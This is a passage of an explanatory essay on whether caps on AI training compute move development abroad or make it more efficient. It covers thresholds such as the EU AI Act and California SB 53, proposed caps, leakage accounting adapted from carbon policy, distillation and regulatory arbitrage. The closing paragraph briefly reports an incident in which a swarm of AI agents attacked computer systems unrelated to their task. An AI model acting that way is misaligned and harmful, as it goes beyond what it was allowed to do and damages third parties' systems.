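# Does Limiting Training Compute Move AI Development Abroad or Make It More Efficient?

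## What limits on training compute are and which ones exist

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single calculation on decimal numbers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled; a chip's operations per second would correspond to the car's speed. *Verification of Frontier AI*, by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones of the day. Training such a model takes more than 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations.

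Some governments attach legal duties to models trained with a great deal of compute, and some legislators and researchers want to ban the largest training runs. If only one country did this, its developers could move the work abroad, use compute more efficiently, or produce less. Which response would dominate depends partly on what the rule restricts, and most rules now in force don't restrict much.

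Two pieces of arithmetic make the legal figures easier to read. For language models of the usual design, engineers estimate compute before training begins:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 FLOP. This total also equals the number of chips, times the operations each chip actually completes per second, times the seconds they run. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. If a developer gets 40% of that in practice, 10^25 FLOP takes 10,000 H100s about 29 days. Over the same period, 10^26 FLOP would take 100,000 chips, and 10^24 FLOP would take 1,000.

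### What has to be in one place

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists data, algorithms and compute as the three technical inputs to AI development, which skilled people combine. Of the three, only compute is tied to a fixed location. During training, the chips work on parts of the same calculation and continually exchange results. Slow links between them waste time, so developers usually put the chips together in large data centres. A site with 10,000 H100s draws roughly 15 megawatts, including servers and cooling, and needs a grid connection that can supply that much power.

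The other parts of AI development move easily between countries. Engineers can start and supervise a training run from another continent. Data, code and the finished model are files that anyone who has them can copy. A company can also pay for a data centre in another country, or use one there through a cloud service without owning or importing chips (remote rental). The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists renting capacity in other jurisdictions as a workaround for verification schemes that depend on where the hardware is. A developer can therefore move its training abroad while its offices, staff and shareholders stay.

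### Why governments regulate compute

The case for regulating compute is that it is easier to control than the other inputs to AI development. Restricting an algorithm means stopping people from copying an idea, whereas chips are physical objects. Sastry and colleagues identify four related properties. Large training runs are detectable because they use thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Chips are excludable, meaning that a seller or a state can keep them from a particular user. Compute is also quantifiable, and few firms supply it. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board.

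Training compute also correlates loosely with what regulators care about. Models trained with more compute make fewer prediction errors, in a fairly smooth relationship, and tend to be more capable. A rule with a high enough threshold covers a handful of companies and exempts universities and small firms. But compute is an imprecise guide to how much harm a model could do, so *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using it as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. Sastry and colleagues add that some narrow models may be dangerous even with little compute, and that controls give people an incentive to evade them.

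Measurements of training compute differ in what they include. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model acquires general knowledge. The EU counts cumulatively, including fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and the generation of synthetic training data. A model can therefore exceed 10^25 FLOP by the EU's count while its published estimate is below that figure.

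### Four kinds of rule

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. Developers may still train models above the threshold if they meet the law's reporting, testing or documentation requirements.

A cap on a single run forbids training with more than a set amount of compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Such a cap does not limit how many smaller runs a developer may do. Sastry and colleagues discuss ways to enforce one, including a physical limit on the networking between chips, which would make very large clusters hard to assemble.

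A cap on total compute limits how much a company or a country can use, and the developer decides whether to use it on one large run or fifty small ones. The regulator could divide the total into tradable permits, which would also put a price on wasteful training. Halting data-centre construction is a cruder version, since it freezes the stock of machines rather than the number of operations.

An export control requires sellers to get a government licence before sending listed goods or technology to certain countries or users. It limits the supply of those goods abroad but doesn't restrict training at home. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in this way since October 2022.

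The main examples stood as follows in early October 2026:

| Rule or proposal | Kind | Figure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | In force |
| California SB 53 | Threshold | 10^26 FLOP | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Threshold | 10^26 FLOP | Revoked, January 2025 |
| US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Temporary cap on a single run, then approval | 10^25 operations | Bill, September 2026 |
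| US AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Halt to construction, with export ban | 20 megawatts (one of two tests) | Bill, March 2026 |
| Draft agreement by Scher and colleagues | International cap on a single run | 10^24 FLOP | Research proposal |
| US chip controls on China | Export control | Set by chip performance | In force, often revised |

### The thresholds

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold that a government put into effect. It required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025, and no binding federal rule has replaced it. According to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Trump signed an order in June 2026 that set up a voluntary process for developers to share frontier models with the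 government before release. According to the unofficial bill tracker Congress Docket, a Senate bill, the AI Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would again use the figure of 10^26 operations, this time in its definition of an advanced system.

The EU AI Act, adopted in June 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025 and cover models sold in the EU wherever they were trained. The trade outlet Forkast reports that the EU has begun enforcement by sending formal requests for information to more than 30 AI companies.

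California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, passed the state Senate 37 to 0, according to the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025). Newsom signed it in September 2025. Since January 2026, developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations have had to publish certain safety information and report critical incidents, with heavier duties for the largest companies.

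None of these laws forbids a training run because of its size. A company that can afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP can usually afford the paperwork too. This is a reason to expect thresholds alone to move very little development abroad.

### The proposed caps

No government appears to have enacted a hard cap on domestic training compute, either per run or nationally. Proposals show what one might look like, and their drafters were clearly worried that work would move elsewhere.

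*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) set out an early version, a worldwide moratorium that borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The later draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is more detailed. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training above 10^24 FLOP and required approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep chips with more than the combined capacity of 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored sites. On the assumptions used above, 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days but would need some five years to reach 10^24, so the limit on unmonitored hardware would do much to enforce the cap.

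Scher and colleagues would cap training at 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the roughly 4 × 10^24 they estimate was used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. They also expect a cap to become less restrictive as training methods improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms were worth a doubling of the compute budget every nine months. At that rate, after three years a developer could do with 10^24 FLOP what had once taken 16 times as much. The draft agreement therefore also restricts research on training methods. If the United States paused alone, Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They concede that the political will for an international agreement does not yet exist.

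The bill in Congress closest to a domestic cap is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban systems that exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Its compute limit is temporary. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations would stop immediately, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had issued rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

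The bill had no number when its sponsors presented it, and it faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar answer that the bill would make it American policy to seek such agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence projects abroad.

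Sanders had already tied a domestic limit to an export ban in S. 4214, a bill of 25 March 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws on product safety, workers' share of the gains and the effects on local communities. It defines an AI data centre as any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", or any site above 20 megawatts with either very dense server racks or liquid cooling. Twenty megawatts could power perhaps 13,000 or 14,000 H100s, enough to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about three weeks. Existing centres could keep training, so the bill would stop American capacity from growing but would not limit the size of each run.

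The bill's fourth section would require the Secretary of Commerce to prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for large-scale training and deployment, to any country without comparable laws. This would prevent a developer from shipping its American chips to a country with no moratorium. As of June 2026, Congress Docket's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) showed no action on the bill after its referral to committee on the day Sanders introduced it.

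### What this leaves as evidence

No government has enacted a cap on training compute, so we can only estimate how developers would respond to one from weaker rules, such as compute thresholds, and from export controls. Neither is a close match. Thresholds are a poor guide because a developer that moves to avoid one saves only the cost of compliance. Companies staying where they are under SB 53 would therefore be weak evidence that they would stay under a ban on their next model.

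Export controls restrict the quantity of compute, so China's experience under them is the most useful evidence available. It probably overstates how easily a company could evade a cap at home, because the Chinese government has good reason to help its developers get around American rules, while a government that capped its own developers would be policing them. But a cap that covered only American soil, with no export ban attached, would be easier to avoid by building abroad than export controls are. An American company under such a cap could buy the most advanced Nvidia chips and install them in most of the world, while a company headquartered in China needs an American licence to buy them even for a site in a third country.

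## How relocation, efficiency and lost output are told apart

Suppose a country caps training compute, and a year later its data centres are using 40% less compute for training. Developers could have trained models abroad, found methods that need less compute, or gone without some models, and any of these could produce the same drop. Environmental economists face the same problem when a country's pollution falls after a new law, and they developed most of the tools for separating these responses.

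### What can move

People who say that AI development will "move abroad" may mean any of four things, which show up in different statistics.

A company can move its legal home, its headquarters or the place where its staff work. That affects which courts and tax offices have authority over it, but the chips can stay where they are, so compute use need not change.

A developer can move its data centre, usually by building the next site in another country and letting the old one age. The move is slow and first shows up as foreign investment. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) describes the same pattern in climate policy, where firms that face a carbon price may shift their investment over the long run to stay competitive.

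A developer can move a training run to chips that are already abroad, whether it owns or rents them. Trade and construction figures would probably not show this, since no machine crosses a border and nobody builds anything new.

Foreign rivals' share of the world's AI development can also rise without any company or data centre moving. If a capped developer cancels a model and its customers go to a foreign competitor, which trains more to serve them, development has relocated. But if the capped developers shrink and the rivals do only what they would have done without the cap, the rivals' share rises even though no development has relocated.

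Home compute here means training operations on chips inside the country with the limit, whoever owns the chips, so an American company's training run in another country is foreign compute. If compute were counted by the company's nationality instead, that run would count as American, and moving it abroad would not change the count.

### The identity

With the border drawn this way, home compute is a product of three quantities:

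C = Y × s × e

C is home training compute, Y is the world's output of AI models, and s is the home country's share of that output, so Y × s is home output. The last term, e, is home compute intensity, the compute that home developers use per unit of output. The equation therefore holds by definition, so we can't use it to tell what caused a change.

The idea comes from a 1991 working paper by Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger on how the North American Free Trade Agreement might affect pollution. They reasoned that trade could change emissions through the size of the economy (the scale effect), its mix of industries (the composition effect) and the dirtiness of each industry's methods (the technique effect). Copeland and Taylor gave the argument a formal version in 1994. Cherniwchan and Taylor (2021), in *International Trade and the Environment*, write it as

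Z = S × Σ EᵢΦᵢ

where Z is a country's pollution, S is its total output, Φᵢ is industry i's share of that output and Eᵢ is the industry's pollution per unit of output. Levinson applied this kind of accounting to American manufacturing between 1987 and 2001. He attributed nearly 80% of the fall in its emission intensity, for four common air pollutants, to the technique effect.

The compute version changes the middle term. In the pollution equation, composition is the mix of industries inside one country, whereas s describes how production of a single good, AI models, is divided between home and abroad. A factory's output and production method determine its pollution, but under a binding compute cap the law sets C, and the quantities on the other side of the equation have to adjust until their product matches it. A large intensity term therefore reflects how developers coped with the cap and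 isn't evidence that greater efficiency reduced compute.

Percentage changes in Y, s and e don't add up to the percentage change in C, but changes in their natural logarithms do:

ln(C₁/C₀) = ln(Y₁/Y₀) + ln(s₁/s₀) + ln(e₁/e₀)

### A worked example

In a hypothetical country, developers use 100 units of compute before a limit and 60 after it. Their methods also improve, reducing the compute needed for each unit of output from 1 unit to 0.8. Home output therefore falls from 100 to 75. Foreign developers keep their old methods and increase their output from 50 to 60. The last column of the table changes one assumption, holding foreign output at 50.

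| | Before the limit | After, foreign output grows | After, foreign output stays at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home compute (C) | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Home intensity (e) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Home output | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| Foreign compute and output | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| World output (Y) | 150 | 135 | 125 |
| Home share (s) | 66.7% | 55.6% | 60% |
| Log change from scale | | −0.105 | −0.182 |
| Log change from share | | −0.182 | −0.105 |
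| Log change from intensity | | −0.223 | −0.223 |
| Total log change in C | | −0.511 | −0.511 |

When foreign output grows, lower intensity accounts for about 44% of the log change in home compute, the smaller home share for 36% and lower world output for the rest. The share term can be negative without any relocation, so it is not a measure of relocation. In the last column, foreign developers do exactly what they did before the limit, but the home share still falls from 66.7% to 60% because home output has shrunk, and the share term is −0.105.

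Counting output directly separates the three responses more clearly. With the old methods, 60 units of compute would have produced 60 units of output, 40 fewer than before. Better methods recover 15 of those 40, foreign developers supply another 10, and the remaining 15 are lost worldwide. If foreign output stays at 50, better methods still recover 15, but the loss is 25.

The leakage rate is the rise in foreign compute divided by the fall in home compute. Foreign compute rises by 10 and home compute falls by 40, so the rate is 25% and world compute falls by 30. The leakage rate for output is higher, at 40%, because foreign output rises by 10 and home output falls by only 25. The two rates are equally valid, but a government that worries about what AI models can do should care more about the rate for output.

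The example keeps the foreign developers' intensity at 1. If they needed 1.2 units of compute for each additional unit of output, their extra 10 units of output would take 12 units of compute, and leakage would be 30%. In climate policy, for example, the OECD paper *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, which covers 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020, finds that carbon taxes and emissions trading raised both the volume and the carbon intensity of imports.

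### What would have happened without the limit

The leakage rate for compute is modeled on the one for carbon. The UN's climate science panel, the IPCC (2007), defined carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries acting to cut them, divided by the reduction inside those countries. *Challenges in the Measurement of Leakage Risk* (Fowlie and Reguant, 2018) makes the causal condition explicit by defining leakage as the foreign increase that a domestic regulation induces, which excludes any increase that would have happened anyway.

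That condition is hard to check. Resources for the Future's *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse* points out that production can shift for reasons unrelated to policy, such as growing demand in other regions. Suppose the foreign developers in the worked example would have expanded from 50 to 60 anyway, because their own customers wanted more. Every number in the table's middle column would stay the same, but the true leakage rate would be zero.

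The change in home compute also has to be measured against what would have happened without the limit. Suppose home compute would have grown from 100 to 150 and foreign compute from 50 to 75. The limit then cut home compute by 90, and foreign compute, at 60, is 15 lower than it would have been. The leakage rate is −15/90, or about −17%. The same observed figures can therefore support a leakage rate of 25%, zero or less than zero, depending on what would have happened without the limit.

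This is a serious problem for AI because the baseline moves so fast. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, cite an estimate that the training compute of frontier models has grown four- to fivefold each year. At that pace, a limit might slow the growth of domestic compute sharply and still leave it higher than the year before. Foreign compute would almost certainly rise too, with or without leakage.

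A negative rate is possible in practice. Chen and colleagues describe how a carbon price can encourage cleaner technology that spreads to countries without one and reduces emissions there. The parallel for compute is less certain, because foreign developers could use a more efficient training method either to save compute or to train better models with the same amount. A limit that came with an export ban, as in Sanders's data-centre bill, could reduce foreign compute more directly. Lower demand at home can have the opposite effect by making chips cheaper abroad.

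Researchers construct the missing baseline in two main ways. One is to simulate it. Chen and colleagues collected leakage rates from 25 modelling studies of emissions trading. The rates ranged from −8.25% to 90%, with a mean of about 27%. (The invented 25% in the worked example is close to that mean only by chance.) Part of the spread reflects real differences between schemes, but the choice of model also matters. After the reviewers allowed for carbon prices, the share of world emissions covered and measures against leakage, studies that simulated how all markets adjust together had rates about 17 percentage points lower than the others.

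The other way is to compare those a rule affects with those it doesn't. Ideally, as Cherniwchan and Taylor explain, a government would assign a regulation to some industries at random and researchers would compare their trade with that of the rest. Without such an experiment, Grossman and Krueger compared industries with high and low pollution-control costs and found little sign that regulation sent production to Mexico. But costs differ between industries for many reasons, and governments may tighten or relax rules in response to trade. Similarly, a country might cap training compute because its developers are far ahead, and that lead could itself affect how much they lose to foreign rivals.

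A study of a single rule can be more convincing when it follows the same activity across the border. Cherniwchan and Taylor describe research by Tanaka and colleagues on the recycling of lead-acid batteries after the United States tightened its limit on airborne lead in 2009. Lead levels fell near American recycling plants, exports of batteries to Mexico rose, and Mexican plants recycled more of them. Each change could have another explanation, but together they are hard to explain without relocation. For compute, similar evidence might be a developer cancelling a planned site at home and ordering the same capacity abroad soon after a limit becomes law.

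Even a good comparison fails when the rule barely constrains companies. In *Revisiting Carbon Leakage*, Misch and Wingender (2021) note that most after-the-fact studies find limited leakage, and that critics often attribute this to how little carbon prices have varied historically. They used energy prices instead, which vary much more between countries and industries, and concluded that leakage could be larger than existing estimates suggest. Studies of limits on training compute have no obvious substitute measure so far, and they have few cases to compare because a handful of companies do most of the frontier training.

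### Efficiency gains that are not a response

The intensity term needs a baseline too, because training methods improve whether or not anyone limits compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, express this with a function. If a developer spends a compute budget b, the model's performance is

p = f(b)

where f stands for the methods available at the time. As methods improve, the same b gives a higher p. Equivalently, the budget needed for a fixed p falls, and that falling budget is compute intensity for a model of a stated performance.

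In the worked example, intensity falls from 1 to 0.8. If it would have fallen to 0.85 without the limit, then −0.163 of the −0.223 is ordinary progress and only −0.061 is a response to the limit (the parts differ slightly from the total because of rounding). If ordinary progress is fast enough, the response to the limit changes sign. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of two to six each year. At a factor of two, intensity would have fallen to 0.5 after a year without a limit, so a country that reached only 0.8 would have improved more slowly than usual.

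Pollution data are easy to misread in the same way. Carbon dioxide went almost unregulated in most countries for decades, yet Cherniwchan and Taylor report that its emissions per unit of output fell substantially within industries, as those of regulated pollutants did. Regulation therefore can't have been the only cause of the fall in emissions per unit of output.

A country's average efficiency can also improve without any developer becoming more efficient. Suppose the home country has two developers, each producing 50 units of output. One uses 40 units of compute and the other, with poorer methods, uses 60. After the limit, the less efficient developer closes and the other expands, using 60 units of compute to produce 75 units of output. National intensity falls from 1 to 0.8, as in the table, although neither developer changed its training methods. Cherniwchan and Taylor cite research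 on American factories in which such shifts between firms, along with entry and exit, accounted for over 40% of the fall in emission intensity for some pollutants.

Cost figures can also confuse better methods with cheaper computing. Pilz and colleagues distinguish algorithmic efficiency, which is how much performance a developer gets from a given number of operations, from hardware price-performance, which is how many operations a dollar buys. A developer that trains a model for half of last year's price may have better methods, or it may have bought the same operations more cheaply, which doesn't reduce compute intensity. If efficiency is measured in dollars, a rise in chip prices would also appear as a loss of efficiency.

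### How distillation moves compute out of the accounts

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). According to a post by the research group Epoch AI, written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, a full count of the compute used would include the student's training, the teacher's training, and the teacher's generation of the outputs that the student learns from. Compute rules typically count only the student's training.

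Leaving out the compute used to train a distilled model's teacher can greatly overstate the efficiency gain. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Counting only that 3% makes DistilBERT look more than thirty times as efficient, with a small loss of quality. But its developers could not have made it this way without a trained teacher.

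If the student trains at home and the teacher is abroad, the omission also hides relocation. In the worked example, home developers make 75 units of output from 60 of compute. Suppose their methods haven't improved, and 15 further units of compute went into a foreign teacher, 10 to train it and 5 to generate its outputs. The compute behind home output is then 75, and intensity is still 1. The efficiency gain recorded in the accounts was actually compute used abroad. If the count of foreign compute also missed those 15 units, the true rise abroad is 25 rather than 10, and the leakage rate is 25/40, or 62.5%.

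The limit does not always cause the teacher's training, though. If the foreign developer would have trained the teacher anyway for its own customers, the limit caused only the 5 units of extra work to generate outputs, and leakage is 15/40, or 37.5%. Reusing the teacher is also a real saving in compute, because nobody has to repeat its training. That saving might not continue under a limit that covered every country, since future students would need someone to train stronger teachers.

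Carbon accounting partly solves this problem with tables of trade between countries and industries, which Misch and Wingender use to trace the carbon emitted in making a product's foreign inputs. For example, using an electronic device emits little carbon, but manufacturing its parts in several countries can emit a lot. They also cite evidence that rich countries' emissions levelled off in recent decades partly because these countries imported more goods whose production emitted carbon elsewhere. There seem to be no comparable tables showing which AI models helped train which others, and developers have commercial reasons not to publish this information.

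Other inputs raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Epoch AI estimates that generating artificial training text for the model phi-4, with help from OpenAI's stronger GPT-4o, took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training phi-4. Biden's executive order did not count compute used to generate such text, though the EU's law does. Compute rules also usually leave out the training of reward models, which score another model's answers during its training. Developers could do any of this work in a different country from the main training run.

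### Work that shifts from training to use

Developers can also reduce training compute by using more compute for inference, which is running a finished model to answer requests. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe how performance improves with inference compute as well as training compute, for instance when a model writes out a long chain of reasoning or produces many answers and selects one. A developer under a training cap could train a smaller model and let it reason for longer. C would fall and the model might do just as well on a test, in which case the identity would give a higher efficiency even if total compute had risen.

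Inference takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, a third of the 6 that training takes. A model trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore uses as much compute in inference as it did in training once it has processed about 51 trillion tokens. At 500 tokens a request, that is some 100 billion requests. If each request takes 10,000 tokens because the model reasons at length, it is about 5 billion. (These figures leave out the extra work that long texts require, so the real number of long requests would be lower.)

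A smaller training run followed by long reasoning at inference can reduce total compute if people use the model little, but with heavy use it can use more compute than the larger training run would have. An account of compute under a cap should therefore report inference alongside training and state where the inference takes place, because a company can train a model at home and run it in a data centre abroad.

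### What counts as output

All of this assumes that someone can measure Y, but capability has no natural unit, unlike steel, which can be counted in tonnes. Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, a direct measurement such as a model's error in predicting text, from capabilities, the problems a model can solve in the real world. Capabilities can appear abruptly and are harder to predict, so a small fall in performance might leave a model's useful skills intact or remove an important one.

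One way to measure output is by the compute that a fixed set of older methods would have needed to produce the same model. In the worked example, home output is 75 units because developers used 60 units of compute to make what would once have taken 75. But the conversion depends on the test used to compare models. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which had further training in reasoning and took longer to answer. The score rose from 48% to 77% on a set of hard science questions and from 50% to 95% on difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI's best guess, which OpenAI had not confirmed, was that o1 started from GPT-4o and that the reasoning training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. The gain in training efficiency looks very large on these tests, but the same training would show a smaller gain on a test where long reasoning helps less.

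Fifty modest models can match one frontier model in total output on this measure and still be unable to do what it does. A cap on each training run could therefore leave Y almost unchanged even if nobody trained a new frontier model. To detect that loss, a researcher would have to choose a capability level in advance and count only the models that reach it. The researcher would also have to test models under the same conditions before and after the limit. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's o3 did significantly better with tools than without them, with no additional training, so a comparison that allowed tools only after the limit would show an efficiency gain that developers hadn't made.

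## The case that limits send AI development abroad

On this view, if one country caps training compute, most of the work it forbids will happen in other countries instead. This leakage would be close to 100%, and the country would lose much of its AI industry for little gain in safety. Industry groups often make a looser version of this claim about regulation in general. For example, *Antitrust at a Crossroads*, by the app makers' trade group The App Association, warns that capital and talent will leave the United States if it copies the EU's competition rules for large technology platforms. The argument is stronger for a training cap than for most regulations, and it rests on four premises.

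### Why the work could leave

Training can take place almost anywhere with enough chips and electricity. A model in training serves no customers, so its data centre doesn't need to be near them. On the figures used earlier, a month-long run of 10^26 FLOP would draw roughly 150 megawatts, which is less than a large aluminium smelter uses. Many countries could provide that much power. It is less certain that they could get the chips, because a few firms and states control the supply.

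A trained model also costs almost nothing to move across borders. Cement is heavy and cheap, so transport costs protect cement makers from distant competitors with laxer rules. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is a two-terabyte file that a ten-gigabit connection can send in under half an hour. Most customers never download the model and instead send requests to it over the internet. A developer could therefore train abroad and keep selling at home, unless the law also restricted what it could sell.

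The third premise is that the gains from leading are large. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) writes that a company that holds back for even a week risks losing customers, investors and researchers to rivals with better models. She notes that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, calls AI a "glittering prize" that makes restraint very difficult, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.’s Direst Risks* (2026). A cap would keep a company from training the model it needs to compete. The resulting loss would grow as long as its rivals kept improving, whereas the company would pay most of the cost of moving abroad only once.

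Finally, governments are competing to attract AI entrepreneurs and investment, according to Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, three scholars who study technology regulation. They interpret President Trump's January 2025 executive order, which rescinded several of Biden's AI safety measures, as a possible invitation to companies to move operations to the United States. In April 2025, the European Commission announced a plan to make Europe a leader in AI. A country that capped training compute could expect governments like these to try to attract its developers.

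The premise that the finished product is easy to move is the hardest of these to dispute. The others depend more on circumstances. Even together, they don't guarantee that a company can leave, because its home government may have legal means to stop it.

### Moving and being overtaken

Development could shift abroad because regulated developers move, or because they stay and unregulated rivals overtake them. A developer needs chips, a site and a legal way out to move, but it can be overtaken as long as a capable rival continues development. Barriers that stop a developer from leaving therefore don't prevent rivals from overtaking it, and may help them by keeping it under the cap.

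Chinese developers could overtake American ones under an American cap without any leakage, by building only the models they had already planned. A government worried mainly about the global risks of AI might accept that result, but one worried about China's military power would not.

How quickly a rival could catch up depends on the size of the lead and on both sides' speed. Suppose a country's lead is L months, measured as the time a rival would need to cover the gap at its normal pace. If a limit slows the leader to a fraction r of that pace while the rival continues at a fraction q, the lead lasts

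L / (q − r) months

as long as q is larger than r. Otherwise the rival never catches up. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). With a complete American halt (r = 0) and China at its normal pace (q = 1), such a lead would last six to 12 months. If American developers slowed to half speed, it would last 12 to 24. If export controls also held China to three-quarters of its normal pace, it would last 24 to 48. These speeds are invented, but they show why people who favour slowing down often want chip controls as well. A compute cap would probably slow progress rather than stop it, since developers could still improve their methods.

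The formula treats the rival's speed as independent of the leader's, which is doubtful. A developer that improves its models by distilling stronger foreign ones can't keep improving that way if no stronger ones are released. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* reports that Amodei wants a crackdown on alleged distillation by Chinese labs. If those labs rely on distillation as much as that suggests, an American pause would slow them too.

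Events in mid-2026 illustrate how easily customers can switch to Chinese models, but they don't show that limits cause the switch. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) reports that an American export restriction forced Anthropic to suspend activities for two weeks, and that OpenAI scaled back the launch of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request. Meanwhile, Coinbase and Shopify were using Chinese models that anyone can download, and the start-up Lindy had moved all its traffic to China's DeepSeek. But Lindy switched to save money, and companies might have done the same without the restrictions. The restrictions also applied to the release of finished models, not to training compute.

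### A model of regulatory arbitrage

Regulatory arbitrage means taking advantage of differences between countries' rules, for example by putting an activity where the rules are most favourable. Lancieri and colleagues describe it as a game between governments and companies, which begins inside one country:

1. The government decides whether to regulate.
2. If it does, companies decide whether to comply or evade.
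3. If they evade, the government either tolerates it or enforces the rules more aggressively, perhaps by applying its law to conduct abroad.
4. Companies that find the result too costly can leave the market.

Companies and governments both look ahead, so a company is more likely to comply if evasion costs more than compliance, or if it expects the government to respond to evasion with tougher rules. A government may leave a gap in its rules because it lacks the technical skill or political will to close it.

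The game then expands to include many governments and companies, and it can settle into any of four outcomes. The last column of the table applies these outcomes to a compute cap, although the model was built around a different kind of rule.

| Outcome | How it comes about | What it would mean for a compute cap |
|---|---|---|
| Many local regimes | Countries keep different rules and accept some evasion | Developers train where there is no cap and sell where there is one |
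| Harmonization | Differences become so costly that governments coordinate | The main AI countries share a cap, so moving between them gains little |
| Unilateral imposition | Companies follow one powerful market's rules everywhere | Developers obey one country's cap at all their sites |
| Fragmentation | Countries insist on their own regimes whatever the cost | Each bloc trains its own models under its own limit, or none |

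The prediction that developers will move fits a world of many local regimes, where a government caps training but lets companies sell models they trained elsewhere. The prediction that rivals will overtake these developers fits a fragmented world, where Chinese developers, for example, continue under Chinese rules whatever the United States does.

When one government's rules, set on its own, change what companies do in other countries, this is often called the Brussels effect, after the EU's influence on products sold worldwide. When the EU required USB-C charging ports, Apple adopted them globally because making separate versions would have cost more. A cap on domestic training would not have this effect by itself. It governs where and how a company makes a model, so the company has no reason to follow it at a foreign site unless the government requires this for access to its market.

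This difference also makes the model's examples weaker evidence about a training cap. Lancieri and colleagues cite Google, which pulled out of China rather than comply with censorship laws, and Apple and Meta, which delayed or withheld AI products in Europe. In each case the company gave up customers in the regulated market. A developer avoiding a cap would want to keep its customers and move production instead.

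In their journal article *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri and colleagues argue that a government invites arbitrage if it tolerates differences between countries' rules, but risks splitting the market if it tries to stop that arbitrage. They expect fragmentation, with some cooperation among allies, and consider both global harmonization and a Brussels effect for AI unlikely in the near future. Their model is qualitative, so it can't be used to estimate how strict a cap would have to be before a company left.

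### The dispute over pacing in September 2026

The public argument over slowing AI in September 2026 was mostly about being overtaken. It began on 12 September with Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He wrote that companies should improve their models more slowly, without halting training.

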